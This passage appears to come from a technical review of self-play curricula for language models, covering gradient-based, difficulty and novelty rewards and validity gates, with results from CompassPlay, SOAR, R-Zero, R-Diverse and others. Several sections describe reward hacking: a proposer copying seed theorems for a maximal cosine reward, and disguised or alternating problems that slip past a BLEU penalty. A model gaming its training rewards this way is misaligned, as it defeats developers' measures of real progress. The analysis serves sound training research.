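The inner product ranks Task E first because its gradient is long, although most of the step would go in an unrelated direction. The cosine ranks Task D above Task E, but it ranks Task G as highly as Task D, although training on Task G would barely change the solver. A nearly mastered task could have a gradient like Task G's. The method excludes the clearest cases by rewarding only tasks that the solver gets right in some but not all of eight attempts, so it still relies on success rates as a filter.

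The estimate also simplifies learning to one small step towards a known solution, whereas the solver actually learns from its own attempts by reinforcement learning. When the experimenters calculated both gradients from the reinforcement-learning objective instead, a run took 161 GPU-hours rather than 93 and produced lower accuracy. In another pair of runs, the one using the cosine scored higher late in training than the one using the inner product, by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on maths, though the inner product had led on maths for much of the run. The experimenters ran each of these variants only once.

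### Results in coding and mathematics

The main experiment used the *Absolute Zero* training loop with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, as both proposer and solver. The reference was a fixed set of 32 problems from MATH with worked solutions. These problems never appeared in the proposer's prompts, and the solver trained only on coding tasks. The table compares the cosine reward with the original difficulty reward, over three runs each. The first two rows show averages over the last quarter of training, with standard deviations across runs. The last two rows compare the methods at equal compute.

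| Test | Difficulty reward | Cosine reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, three tests | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Maths, five tests | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Coding, after at most 69 GPU-hours | 56.9 | 57.9 | 1.0 |
| Maths, after at most 69 GPU-hours | 48.1 | 48.8 | 0.7 |

The gain on coding is the more convincing one, because the results varied little between runs. On maths, the standard deviation of the cosine runs is larger than the gain. The cosine reward also makes training about a third more expensive, at 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps compared with 71, and at equal cost its lead shrinks. After 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead on both subjects. (A later section takes up the comparison with training the solver alone.)

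The two methods also had different information. *CompassPlay* treats maths as outside the training domain because the solver practised only on coding tasks, but the reward steered the proposer towards coding tasks whose gradients resembled those of maths problems. One of the five maths tests comes from the same MATH collection as the reference problems, though the two sets don't overlap. The experiment doesn't include a solver trained directly on the 32 reference problems, so it leaves open whether the gradient reward is the best use of them.

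The experimenters also rebuilt SOAR for this setting. Its single run took 109 GPU-hours to complete 20 rounds. The trained model scored 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on maths, below the untrained model's 46.6% and 40.5%. These scores are weak evidence about SOAR's accuracy, because the rebuilt version differed from the original in five ways and ran for about a tenth as many rounds. But the run illustrates how little information the shared reward carries, since each round's 256 questions received only two to four distinct values.

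### When the proposer copied its reference

The theorem-proving experiment in *CompassPlay* had no outside reference problems with proofs. It used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 target theorems and an adapted version of their training loop. The proposer received a seed (a theorem the solver had already proved) and wrote a new conjecture based on it. The reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of that seed.

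The proposer could easily earn a high reward by copying the seed theorem. An identical theorem can have the same proof, which gives the same gradient and a cosine of 1. The proposer did not have to find a new theorem that taught related skills, and reinforcement learning soon moved it towards copying.

The experimenters measured this with Jaccard similarity, J, the number of tokens (words or symbols) that two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. By iteration 75, J was above 0.8 for 96% of the eligible conjectures. With a plain difficulty reward, that share fell below 1% by iteration 40. In a separate check at iteration 39, 77.5% of the conjectures were identical to their seeds except for theorem names, variable names and spacing.

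The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

An exact copy now earns nothing. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.09, while a newer theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.3 earns 0.28. With this factor, the share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to iteration 150. But the factor and both checks compare only the text. A proposer could in principle restate the seed in different notation and still avoid most of the penalty. (Other ways of rewarding novelty are the subject of a later section.)

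With the corrected reward, the solver proved as many target theorems in 93 iterations as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward. This took 40% fewer GPU-hours (2,787 instead of 4,652). Each method had only one run, however, and after 150 iterations the corrected reward led by just 21 theorems, 2,031 to 2,010. When progress is slow, a lead of a few theorems can correspond to many iterations, so the 40% figure makes the difference in what the solver could prove seem larger than it was.

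Comparing the parts of the reward gives similar results. Between iterations 15 and 115, the combined reward led the difficulty reward by an average of 13.6 theorems. The cosine alone led it by 3.1, despite widespread copying, and novelty alone trailed it by 7.9. The copying may have had little effect because the solver also practises on the target theorems, which limits how much a bad proposer can hold it back.

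### What a reference set presupposes

Rewarding improvement requires deciding what the solver should improve at. Sundaram and colleagues used 359 hard reference problems from MATH and 714 from HARP, all with known answers. CompassPlay needed only 32 problems for coding, but its loss requires complete solutions. Unlike *Absolute Zero*, both approaches therefore use outside data, except in the theorem-proving experiment, where the reference came from the solver's own work.

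The solver must also be able to make measurable progress on the reference problems. Matiisen and colleagues considered rewarding their teacher only for success on the final task, but the solver might fail every attempt at first, leaving the teacher with nothing to learn from. They instead added up the scores on all tasks, assuming that the final task combines skills from the earlier ones. SOAR depends on the solver's rare successes on very hard problems. The loss provides a gradient even when the solver always fails, because it falls as soon as a correct solution becomes slightly more probable, but a lower loss doesn't mean the solver will produce that solution.

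Both methods reward only short-term improvement, over ten updates in SOAR and a single small step in CompassPlay. A task earns no reward if it prepares the solver for later tasks but doesn't yet help on the reference problems. SOAR's rule for replacing the solver helps a little, because it preserves each gain and lets the next questions build on it.

The way a system measures improvement matters too. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards tutoring models for how much a simulated student learns, and finds that this reward favours teaching over giving away answers only if the test measures learning in the right way. Even then, the tutor isn't rewarded for encouraging the student, because encouragement doesn't affect the score. Similarly, a proposer whose reference set contains only calculus problems isn't rewarded for preserving the solver's skill in geometry.

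It also matters whether the proposer can see the reference. SOAR and the coding version of CompassPlay kept the reference problems out of the prompt. In early experiments, Sundaram and colleagues showed their proposer example questions, and it often copied them. The theorem-proving version of CompassPlay showed the proposer a seed and rewarded problems that resembled it. The seed was a theorem the solver had already proved, because the loss requires a proof. The original loop bases its conjectures on unsolved targets, which are closer to what the solver has yet to learn but have no proof from which to calculate a gradient.

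## The case for rejecting invalid tasks before training

Sundaram and colleagues' solver improved even though a judge model rated most of its practice answers as wrong. Pu and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion after self-play runs of up to 700 steps on Python programs. In their runs, whether the model learned or collapsed depended on having a validity gate, and much less on the choice of reward.

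Proponents of rejecting invalid tasks before training argue that a self-play system has two separate controls: a gate that determines which tasks reach the solver, and rewards that determine how the solver changes in response. If a task's recorded answer is wrong, training on it makes correct reasoning less likely, and the reward can't repair the task. They conclude that developers who keep refining rewards while admitting every task are working on the wrong part of the system.

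### Three checks on a Python program

In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the pair has to pass three checks.

1. Python runs the program on the input. The program must finish without an error and return something.
2. A filter rejects any program that uses one of 15 listed modules or functions. The stated aim is to protect the computer, but the list also includes `random`, `time` and `datetime`, which can make a program's output unpredictable.
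3. Python runs the program again on the same input, and the two outputs must match.

A proposal that fails any check receives −1, the lowest possible reward. One that passes is added to a store of training tasks, even if its reward is 0 because the solver always succeeds or always fails. The checks therefore determine which tasks the solver can practise on, and the proposer's reward only influences what the proposer writes next. When a round produces too few valid tasks, the system fills the batch from the store.

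The third check is only an approximation. Zhao and colleagues define a valid program as one that gives the same output every time it runs, but they limited the check to two runs to save computation. A program that prints the result of a fair coin flip passes this check half the time, and whichever side came up becomes the "correct" answer. With n runs, the chance of passing is 1/2^(n−1), so a third run would halve the pass rate for such programs, and ten runs would reduce it to about 0.2%.

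The penalty for failing the check helps to cover this gap. If the solver guesses heads and tails equally often, a coin-flip program that passes the check earns the proposer about 0.5, and one that fails earns −1. The average is about −0.25, so almost any valid program would earn the proposer more.

A coin flip that used Python's `random` module would already fail the second check, so the third check matters mainly for randomness from other sources, some of which it can miss. The published code calls the function twice within one script, but Python sets the seed that affects the order of strings in a set only once, at startup. A function that turns the set {"red", "green", "blue"} into a list will therefore give the same order in both calls, but may give a different one the next time Python starts. Running the program in two separate Python sessions could reveal the problem, while adding more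 calls to the same script would not.

### Seven runs, with and without a gate

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, as both proposer and solver. The solver had to predict what a Python function would output. The gate allowed a program into the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the gate, every response the system could read as a task entered the training data, including programs that crash.

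They also varied what each role's reward depended on. In some runs, the solver was rewarded when its answer matched Python's output. In others, the reward was based on agreement among 16 attempts, and each attempt received a reward equal to the share of attempts that gave the same answer. If ten attempts gave 7, each of those ten received 10/16, whether or not 7 was correct.

In every run, the proposer's reward was 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate. In some runs, the system checked the solver's answers against Python's output, and in others against the answer the proposer claimed was correct. The table gives final accuracy on Python and on a much simpler artificial language, described below. Before training, the model scored 0.14 on Python and about 0.53 on the simpler language.

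| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Python's output | Python's output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Python's output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Python's output | Python's output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's own claim | Python's output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Python's output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
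| Off | Proposer's own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

(For the simpler language, "Python's output" means the output of that language's own interpreter.)

On Python, all three runs with the gate learned, while scores in all four runs without it fell almost to zero. The runs without the gate also collapsed on two tasks they had not practised, predicting a function's input and writing code.

The proposer's reward is the same one that led to the impossible Task A in the first section. It did less harm here because a program that passes the gate has a definite output. The proposer could still propose programs too hard for the solver to follow, but it could earn a reward from a task with no right answer only if that task wrongly passed the two-run check.

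The success of the agreement reward is less surprising than it looks, because the gate has to run each program, which produces the correct answer. Pu and colleagues emphasise that the reward has no access to correct answers, but withholding them would save a developer no work in this setting. The result would be more useful for tasks whose validity a program can check without finding the answer.

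### Two routes to collapse

The solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed by settling on wrong answers. Suppose ten of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other six give the right one. Each wrong attempt earns 0.625 and each right one 0.375. Under GRPO, the wrong attempts have an advantage of about +0.77 and the right ones about −1.29, so the update makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not move the solver away from the wrong answer.

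Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the gate, the difference reached about 1.0, the maximum, within roughly 200 steps. The solver's attempts then nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. One might hope that bad tasks would earn little reward and so have little influence on training, but an agreement reward can be highest on exactly those tasks. (A later section asks when agreement can stand in for correct answers.)

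The solvers rewarded on Python's output failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the training data filled with programs with ambiguous outputs, like those in the first section, and a solver's score became a less and less reliable measure of whether it had reasoned correctly.

This explains why the solver would stop improving, but it explains less clearly why its accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%. Switching off the gate let in both crashing and ambiguous programs, and no run admitted only one kind, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the damage came from ambiguity.

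Two Python runs had no gate and rewarded the solver for agreement. Unexpectedly, the solver reached its false consensus in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used Python's output than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer with access to true answers writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to converge. Because the solver's reward doesn't distinguish right from wrong, the attempts can converge on the wrong answer.

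There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The gate also keeps the training data clean, yet the same pair of rewards produced an accuracy of 0.67 with the gate on, so clean tasks alone can't cause the collapse. The paper also argues elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The final scores in the simpler language count against the explanation too, at 0.38 with the better-informed proposer and 0.18 with the other. These scores don't refute the paradox, which concerns speed rather than final accuracy, but the evidence for it is a comparison of two training runs.

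### How much leakage a solver tolerates

A real gate will sometimes admit invalid tasks. To measure how much this matters, Pu and colleagues had the gate admit each invalid task with a fixed probability. They tested seven probabilities from 0 to 100%, with the solver rewarded for agreement and the proposer relying on its own claims.

The leak rate is the share of invalid proposals deliberately let through, not the share of invalid tasks in the training data. If half of all proposals are invalid, a 40% leak rate lets in 20 invalid tasks for every 50 valid ones, so 29% of the data is invalid. The rate also excludes invalid tasks that the unmodified gate misses. That gate checks two runs, so it admits half of all tasks whose output is a fair coin flip.

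The training figures worsened before test accuracy did. At a leak rate of 5%, the difference between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output-prediction test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%, the next rate tested.

A broader average, which included easier and less closely related tests, hid this collapse. At a leak rate of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%. The difference between agreement and accuracy gave a much earlier warning, but computing it requires correct answers, which a developer using an agreement reward may not have.

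Pu and colleagues contrast these results with research on fixed sets of problems, where a verifier with up to 15% of its labels wrong still gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. They argue that self-play is more fragile because bad tasks also lead the proposer to write more bad tasks. That is plausible, but they always trained the proposer along with the solver, so we can't tell from their runs how much of the fragility comes from this feedback.

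Another run, in which the gate was strict for the first 150 steps and then leaked at 5%, raises doubts about how precise the thresholds are. Its accuracy kept pace with the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it fell to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. At step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686. Pu and colleagues conclude that relaxing the gate is harmful even after a stable start. But the run that leaked at 5% from the beginning averaged 0.668 late in training, so the later, shorter exposure apparently did far more damage than the longer one. Chance differences between runs may explain this better than the timing of the leak.

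### The same test without ambiguous programs

The paper's main claim is that strictly filtering out invalid tasks keeps training stable with any of the rewards tested, and that no reward can do so without a strict filter. Whether the second part holds depends on the environment.

Pu and colleagues built a small language to separate the effects of training from the peculiarities of Python. It has two whole-number variables and 15 operators, such as ADD, MAX and a conditional. A typical expression might be MAX(x, ADD(y, 3)). The interpreter returns a single whole number or rejects the expression for errors such as division by zero. The language has no sets, decimals or side effects, and the model could not have learned its syntax before the experiment.

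In this language, solvers rewarded on the interpreter's output did not collapse without the gate. They scored 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting value of 0.53. The run with the gate and the same solver reward reached 0.61. Each score comes from 150 test problems and has a standard error of about 4 points, so these results don't show whether the gate helped such solvers learn. Solvers rewarded for agreement clearly did worse without a gate, falling to 0.38 and 0.18.

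Pu and colleagues reply that the interpreter is itself a gate, because it already rules out ambiguous outputs. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to saying that a solver needs tasks with a definite correct answer, which either a filter or the environment can supply. When the environment supplies them, the choice of reward matters a good deal. When tasks in the simpler language were not gated, switching the solver's reward from true answers to agreement lowered accuracy by 12 points with one proposer and 40 with the other.

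The collapse of the agreement runs is also harder to explain here, since ambiguity can't be the cause. The gate required an expression to have a value for all 25 combinations of x and y between −2 and 2. Without the gate, expressions that divide by zero could have entered the data. These have no correct answer, so the solver's attempts could agree on anything. The paper doesn't test whether such expressions caused the collapse.

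These results all come from one small model, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. On Python, every run with a strict gate scored at least 0.67, while every run without one scored at most 0.007. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large and consistent. The speed of the paradox and the exact leak thresholds are based on far fewer runs.

The results are also compatible with the success of Sundaram and colleagues' system, SOAR, which kept a trained copy of its solver only if accuracy on problems with known answers had risen. This test could undo some of the harm that a gate prevents by rejecting invalid tasks before training. The loop that Pu and colleagues studied, by contrast, kept every update.

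### A gate inside the proposer's reward

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, combine a gate with a reward for intermediate success. For a task with success rate p, the proposer earns

1 − 2|p − ½| if the task is valid, and 0 otherwise

A valid task with a success rate of 0.4 earns 0.8, and the same task earns nothing if it fails a check. The purpose is to stop the proposer from creating artificial difficulty with badly formed tasks. (The full reward also subtracts a penalty for repetition and gives −1 for responses that the system can't read.)

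Their solver practises logic puzzles and tool calls, in which it must choose the right function and arguments for a user's request. The proposer has a library of "skills", each containing instructions, examples and checking programs for one type of task. After each round, a copy of the original model revises the skills and writes new ones based on promising tasks, and the system retires skills that no longer produce useful tasks. To preserve variety, the proposer uses a skill for only half of the tool-call tasks.

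A tool-call task guided by a skill must have the right format and pass that skill's checks. The current solver then attempts it ten times, and its most common answer must match the proposer's. Matching answers are weaker evidence of validity than running a program. This check rejects a correct task if the solver's most common answer is wrong, and it accepts a wrong answer if the proposer and solver make the same mistake. A program checks the logic puzzles more reliably by confirming that each has exactly one solution.

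Huang and colleagues tested variants of the system on tool calls with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average over seven tests.

| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 66.7 |
| Skills chosen with equal probability | 64.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 64.6 |
| Initial skills never updated | 64.4 |
| No skills, only filtering after generation | 64.1 |
| Difficulty measured with the original solver | 63.7 |
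| Original proposer, and difficulty measured with the original solver | 63.5 |
| Model before training | 60.2 |

None of these variants removes only the gate. Even the version without skills filters its tasks, so the table doesn't show how much filtering contributed. Huang and colleagues gained 2.6 points beyond filtering, and most of that gain depended on updating the skills, since the fixed initial library added only 0.3 points. Each score averages eight attempts per test problem, which doesn't account for differences between training runs, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

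Gates are limited in practice because they can reject bad tasks but can't produce good ones. Without skills, the models in the experiments never wrote enough valid logic puzzles to start training. On tool calls, Ministral-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, started at 20.7 and reached 20.8 with filtering alone and 63.6 with skills. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure without skills to the model's inability to write valid tasks without guidance.

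Generating, testing and filtering the solver's tasks also took 57% of the system's running time, compared with 10% for training the solver. Even with a strict filter and a capable proposer, a system can run short of new tasks, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A validity gate checks only that a task has a usable answer, so it can admit tasks that aren't worth practising. In *Absolute Zero*, a program that returns its input unchanged passes all three checks, and so does one that repeats a simple calculation a thousand times. Valid theorems can also be useless, as a later section describes.

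Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make tasks harder automatically. In about half of the proposals, they prompted the proposer to build its new program from one to three earlier ones, hoping that difficulty would accumulate. A filter confirmed that the new program used the earlier ones, but the new program often just returned an earlier one's result, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). Such a program runs, gives the same output every time and contains the required parts, but it is no harder than the program it copies.

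They suggest also checking that f(g(x)) differs from g(x), though they did not try it. A proposer could pass that check by having f add 1 to g(x). Each new rule excludes a pattern the developers have already noticed, whereas a reward for learning progress or measured improvement would, in principle, give little to any useless task.

Stricter rules can also remove useful material. Some of the programs contained comments that explained how they worked, or variables that revealed the answer. Zhao and colleagues removed the comments in one experiment and the variables in another, expecting the tasks to become harder, but performance dropped both times. They suggest that the comments acted as hints, which made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. When the variables were removed, the proposer may have learned less because its reward depended on an edited program instead of the one it had written.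 The solver may also have benefited from working through problems whose answers were visible. They kept the variables in the final system.

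## The case for rewarding novelty

A validity gate that accepts one useful task will also accept a hundred near-copies of it. Most difficulty rewards don't penalise repetition either, because they score each task without comparing it to the others. If the solver succeeds at Task B 40% of the time, it will probably do about as well on Task B with different numbers, and the proposer earns the same reward for both. Researchers who favour rewarding novelty therefore add a separate term that depends on how much a task differs from the others.

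SOAR's proposers kept producing varied tasks without a novelty term in their reward, perhaps because training on 64 near-copies of a task does little to improve a solver. The case for a novelty term is strongest in systems that reward difficulty.

### Why proposers repeat themselves

Suppose a proposer can write ten families of problem. It picks family k with probability π_k, and problems in that family earn an average reward of r_k. The proposer's expected reward is

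π_1 r_1 + π_2 r_2 + … + π_10 r_10

This is a weighted average, so it is highest when the proposer writes tasks only from the family with the highest reward. If one family has a reward of 0.41 and the other nine have 0.40, reinforcement learning still pushes the proposer towards writing only the first. That family's reward should fall as the solver gets better at it, until another family's reward is higher. But many systems freeze the solver while the proposer trains, so the proposer's tasks can become much less varied before that happens.

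Language models also start from a narrow set of likely problems. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that a proposer with fixed knowledge drifts towards familiar tasks. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the proposer choose its words more randomly, doesn't solve the problem. When Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) raised it to 1.5 and above in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, the proposer could no longer write enough valid question-and-answer pairs to fill a batch.

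### A penalty on shared wording

The simplest method is to show the proposer a few earlier tasks and ask for a different one, as Zhao and colleagues do. However, a prompt can hold only a small part of the history, and nothing in training enforces the request unless the reward also favors novelty. The proposer may even copy the examples instead, as Sundaram and colleagues' did.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) encourages novelty through the reward, by penalising repetition. Its proposer is prompted to write "brand-new" maths questions but isn't shown any past ones. The penalty uses BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

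1. For every pair of questions in a batch, a program calculates the distance 1 − BLEU.
2. It groups questions whose average distance from one another is below 0.5.
3. Each question loses a share of reward equal to its group's share of the batch. The difficulty reward is at most 1, and the total can't fall below 0.

In a batch of 100, a question with 24 near-copies loses 0.25, and a question with none loses 0.01. The penalty is mild when the repetition is spread out, so a proposer that uses ten templates ten times each loses only 0.1 per question.

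Even so, the penalty helped. Qwen3-4B-Base started with a maths average of about 42.6 and reached 49.07 with the full system, but only 45.76 without the penalty, so removing it cost about half the gain. (Another table in the paper gives the full system 49.93.)

It did not prevent a later decline in models of every size. The smallest (0.6 billion parameters) got worse after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. The share of wrong answers in the training data was also growing, which a later section discusses. But the smallest model began to decline when 71% of the answers were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until 49% were correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues therefore suspect that something besides wrong answers, such as a loss of diversity, contributed.

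### Two ways round the penalty

Consider a farm with chickens and rabbits, which have 35 heads and 94 legs between them. How many rabbits are there? Now consider a car park with motorcycles and cars, 20 vehicles and 66 wheels in all. How many cars are there? Both questions lead to the equations

x + y = n
2x + 4y = m

and the answer is m/2 − n, which gives 12 rabbits and 13 cars. A solver that has mastered the first question has little left to learn from the second. But the two texts share so few word sequences that BLEU treats them as unrelated, and a proposer could fill a batch with such disguises at almost no cost.

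A proposer can also alternate between two types of problem. In round 1 it writes only puzzles like these, each with its own story. In round 2 it writes only remainder problems, such as finding a number that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. In round 3 it goes back to the puzzles. The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so it doesn't count the round 3 puzzles as repeats of those in round 1. The solver could train this way for many rounds and practise only two methods.

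### What happened when the penalty fell

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found signs of both patterns in R-Zero. As training went on, the measured repetition penalty fell, while questions became more alike within each round and more like those of earlier rounds. They also had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

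The level of these figures depends on a strict definition of duplicates. GPT-4o was told to count two problems as duplicates if they needed the same core technique, and to favour that verdict when in doubt. The rise is also partly ambiguous, because the store of earlier questions grows every round, which makes a close match more likely even if the proposer hasn't changed. But the growing store can't explain why questions within the same round also became more similar.

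The published examples include three questions, from different rounds, that ask how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" keep the vowels apart. Li and colleagues present them as duplicates that BLEU would miss. But two of the three have a BLEU score of about 0.63, well inside R-Zero's limit, so the penalty would have grouped them if they had been in the same batch instead of different rounds.

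A better example of disguise is a pair of word problems that ask how many ways a row of houses can be painted so that no two neighbours match. One has 10 houses and 3 colours, and the other has 20 houses and 10 colours. Both are solved by the same formula, k(k − 1)^(n−1), where n is the number of houses and k is the number of colours.

### Comparing solutions and remembering them

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's training loop but changes how it measures similarity.

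1. A coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each question into a short Python function that solves it. Numbers become arguments called n1 and n2, and chickens or cars become x and y.
2. An embedding model turns the function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar programs get vectors pointing in similar directions.
3. The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

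The farm and car park questions should both become a function that solves the same pair of equations for y, so their similarity should be close to 1. The translation doesn't have to be perfect, since even a faulty program often keeps the structure of the solution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work in fields where questions are hard to express as code.

The system also remembers every earlier question that passed its difficulty filter. For a new question q, the memory penalty is

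P(q) = γ [max cos(φ(q), e) − τ_max]₊ + (1 − γ) [mean cos(φ(q), e) − τ_mean]₊

Here φ(q) is the new question's vector, e runs over the stored vectors, and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with 0. The settings are γ = 0.5, τ_max = 0.5 and τ_mean = 0.25. The maximum detects a near-copy of one earlier question, while the mean detects a question that is similar to many earlier ones without copying any of them.

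Suppose the proposer repeats an earlier question exactly, and its average similarity to the whole memory is 0.35. The penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. As stated in the paper, the difficulty reward is at most 0.5, so a repeated question of ideal difficulty can still earn 0.20. An entirely new question earns no more than that if 80% of the solver's answers agree. The penalty discourages repetition without ruling it out. A second penalty, for similarity within the batch, now also uses the code vectors.

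The solver's training set includes 30% old questions from the memory, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills while the proposer moves on.

### Five rounds of R-Diverse

The table gives the average over seven maths tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.07 | 54.69 |
| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.68 | 55.40 |
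| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.59 | 56.46 |

After three rounds, R-Diverse led by only 1.6 points on the smaller model and 0.7 on the larger. The gap then widened as R-Zero's scores fell and R-Diverse's kept rising. Across the maths tests and three general reasoning tests combined, R-Diverse finished about two points above R-Zero's best result for both models.

The rise was less steady than the averages suggest. Between rounds 3 and 4, the smaller model's average over seven tests rose by 0.95 points, but its AIME 2025 score jumped from 6.25 to 16.04. That jump alone adds 1.4 points to the average, so the other six scores fell slightly on balance. The paper gives no error bars, so small differences between versions could be due to chance. R-Zero's six-point fall on the smaller model is harder to dismiss as chance, especially since Huang, Yu and colleagues had reported a similar decline themselves.

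The proposer's questions became less repetitive. GPT-4o judged 59% of them to be duplicates early on and 53% at the end, even though the growing memory should have raised the figure. The search for variety didn't make the questions much easier or harder. In samples of 200 questions per round, the solver that the proposer was training against answered between 47% and 50.5% correctly.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using the smaller model.

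| Part removed | Maths average |
|---|---|
| None | 52.59 |
| Old questions in the solver's training set | 51.18 |
| Comparison by vectors | 51.05 |
| Translation into code | 50.79 |
| Mean-similarity term | 50.64 |
| Maximum-similarity term | 50.60 |
| Both steps of the code comparison | 50.50 |
| Both similarity terms | 49.88 |
| The whole memory, including old questions | 49.62 |

Every version scored far higher than the 42.9 that R-Zero reached after five rounds. If these variants also trained for five rounds, either the memory or the code comparison alone prevents most of the collapse, and using both adds two or three points.

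Replaying old questions is deliberate repetition, yet it accounts for 1.4 points. A solver evidently benefits from some review, which is also the premise of replay methods for simulated levels. Repetition becomes harmful when the proposer produces nothing else.

The extra components didn't slow training. A round took about 6 hours, compared with 7.5 for R-Zero, because comparing vectors was slightly faster than calculating BLEU for every pair and the developers also made the pipeline more efficient.

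*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes Prism, a related system that divides the space of question embeddings into regions and rewards the proposer for covering them across rounds. A separate gate keeps the questions at a suitable difficulty.

### Withholding part of the vocabulary

Dineen and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and restrict what the proposer can write. Their method, called vocabulary dropout, bans a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary before each batch by setting their probability to zero. The ban exempts the tokens needed to format a question and its answer.

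With 25% of tokens banned in each batch, a fixed phrase of 20 different tokens remains available in only about 0.3% of batches (0.75^20). A proposer can still reword the phrase, but the ban changes with each batch, so it can't keep using one substitute. In principle, it could also keep the same underlying problem and change only the words, which R-Diverse's code comparison guards against.

They tested the method on a version of R-Zero that already had the BLEU penalty. Without dropout, almost all of the proposer's narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. For the smaller model, the average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 50% to 86% in that step, so most questions were already too easy to use. Overlap in wording stayed flat throughout, so it did not reveal the narrowing.

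The proposer's questions had a Vendi score about 15 higher with 25% of the vocabulary banned. The table gives the solver's average score on six maths tests after five rounds.

| Proposer | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Solver before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| No dropout | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% of vocabulary banned | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% of vocabulary banned | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| Best alternative for preserving randomness | 38.7 | 41.6 |

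The stronger ban improved the larger model by 4.4 points but hurt the smaller one. Dineen and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to express the same thing and can work around missing tokens more easily.

The 4.4-point difference is uncertain. Two competition tests, AMC and AIME 2025, account for 3.1 of those points, and the undropped system's AMC score has a standard error of 7.7 points. The comparison system was also unusually weak. It improved the larger model by only half a point, while R-Zero as published gained about five points on a somewhat different set of tests. Training the solver on the proposer's stated answers, instead of on the solver's own majority vote, is one change that may matter.

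A separate experiment tested the questions outside the loop by training a new 4-billion-parameter solver on them. GPT-5-mini solved the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter proposers, and the training data included only those with matching answers (20–31%). The solver reached 41.3 with questions written under dropout and 38.2 with questions written without it. This suggests that the questions themselves were better, though it compares single training runs.

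Although dropout made the larger proposer's questions more varied, by the last round its stated answers were correct for only 32% of them, compared with 38% without dropout. But far more of the questions had a suitable difficulty (17.6% instead of 6.4%), so the proposer still produced about twice as many usable questions with correct answers (325 instead of 163). Among these, the Vendi score was only 2.8 higher with dropout, so much of the extra variety came from questions that were too easy, too hard or wrongly answered.

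Dropout also lowered the average by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote tasks for a 4-billion-parameter solver, and it gave no consistent benefit to a small model already trained to follow instructions. It probably aids exploration only for particular pairs of models.

### New but pointless

A proposer rewarded only for novelty could forever produce strings of random letters or questions about the 417th digit of some arbitrary product, because each would differ from every earlier task. Similarly, a television that keeps showing new images can hold a curious agent's attention. In the *CompassPlay* experiment on theorems, rewarding novelty alone did worse than a plain difficulty reward.

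The usual reply is to combine novelty with learnability. R-Zero and R-Diverse both do this by subtracting for repetition instead of paying for novelty. A question can then never earn more than its difficulty reward, and nonsense that the solver always fails earns nothing however original it is. (Their difficulty reward depends on agreement among answers, so an ambiguous question can still score well.)

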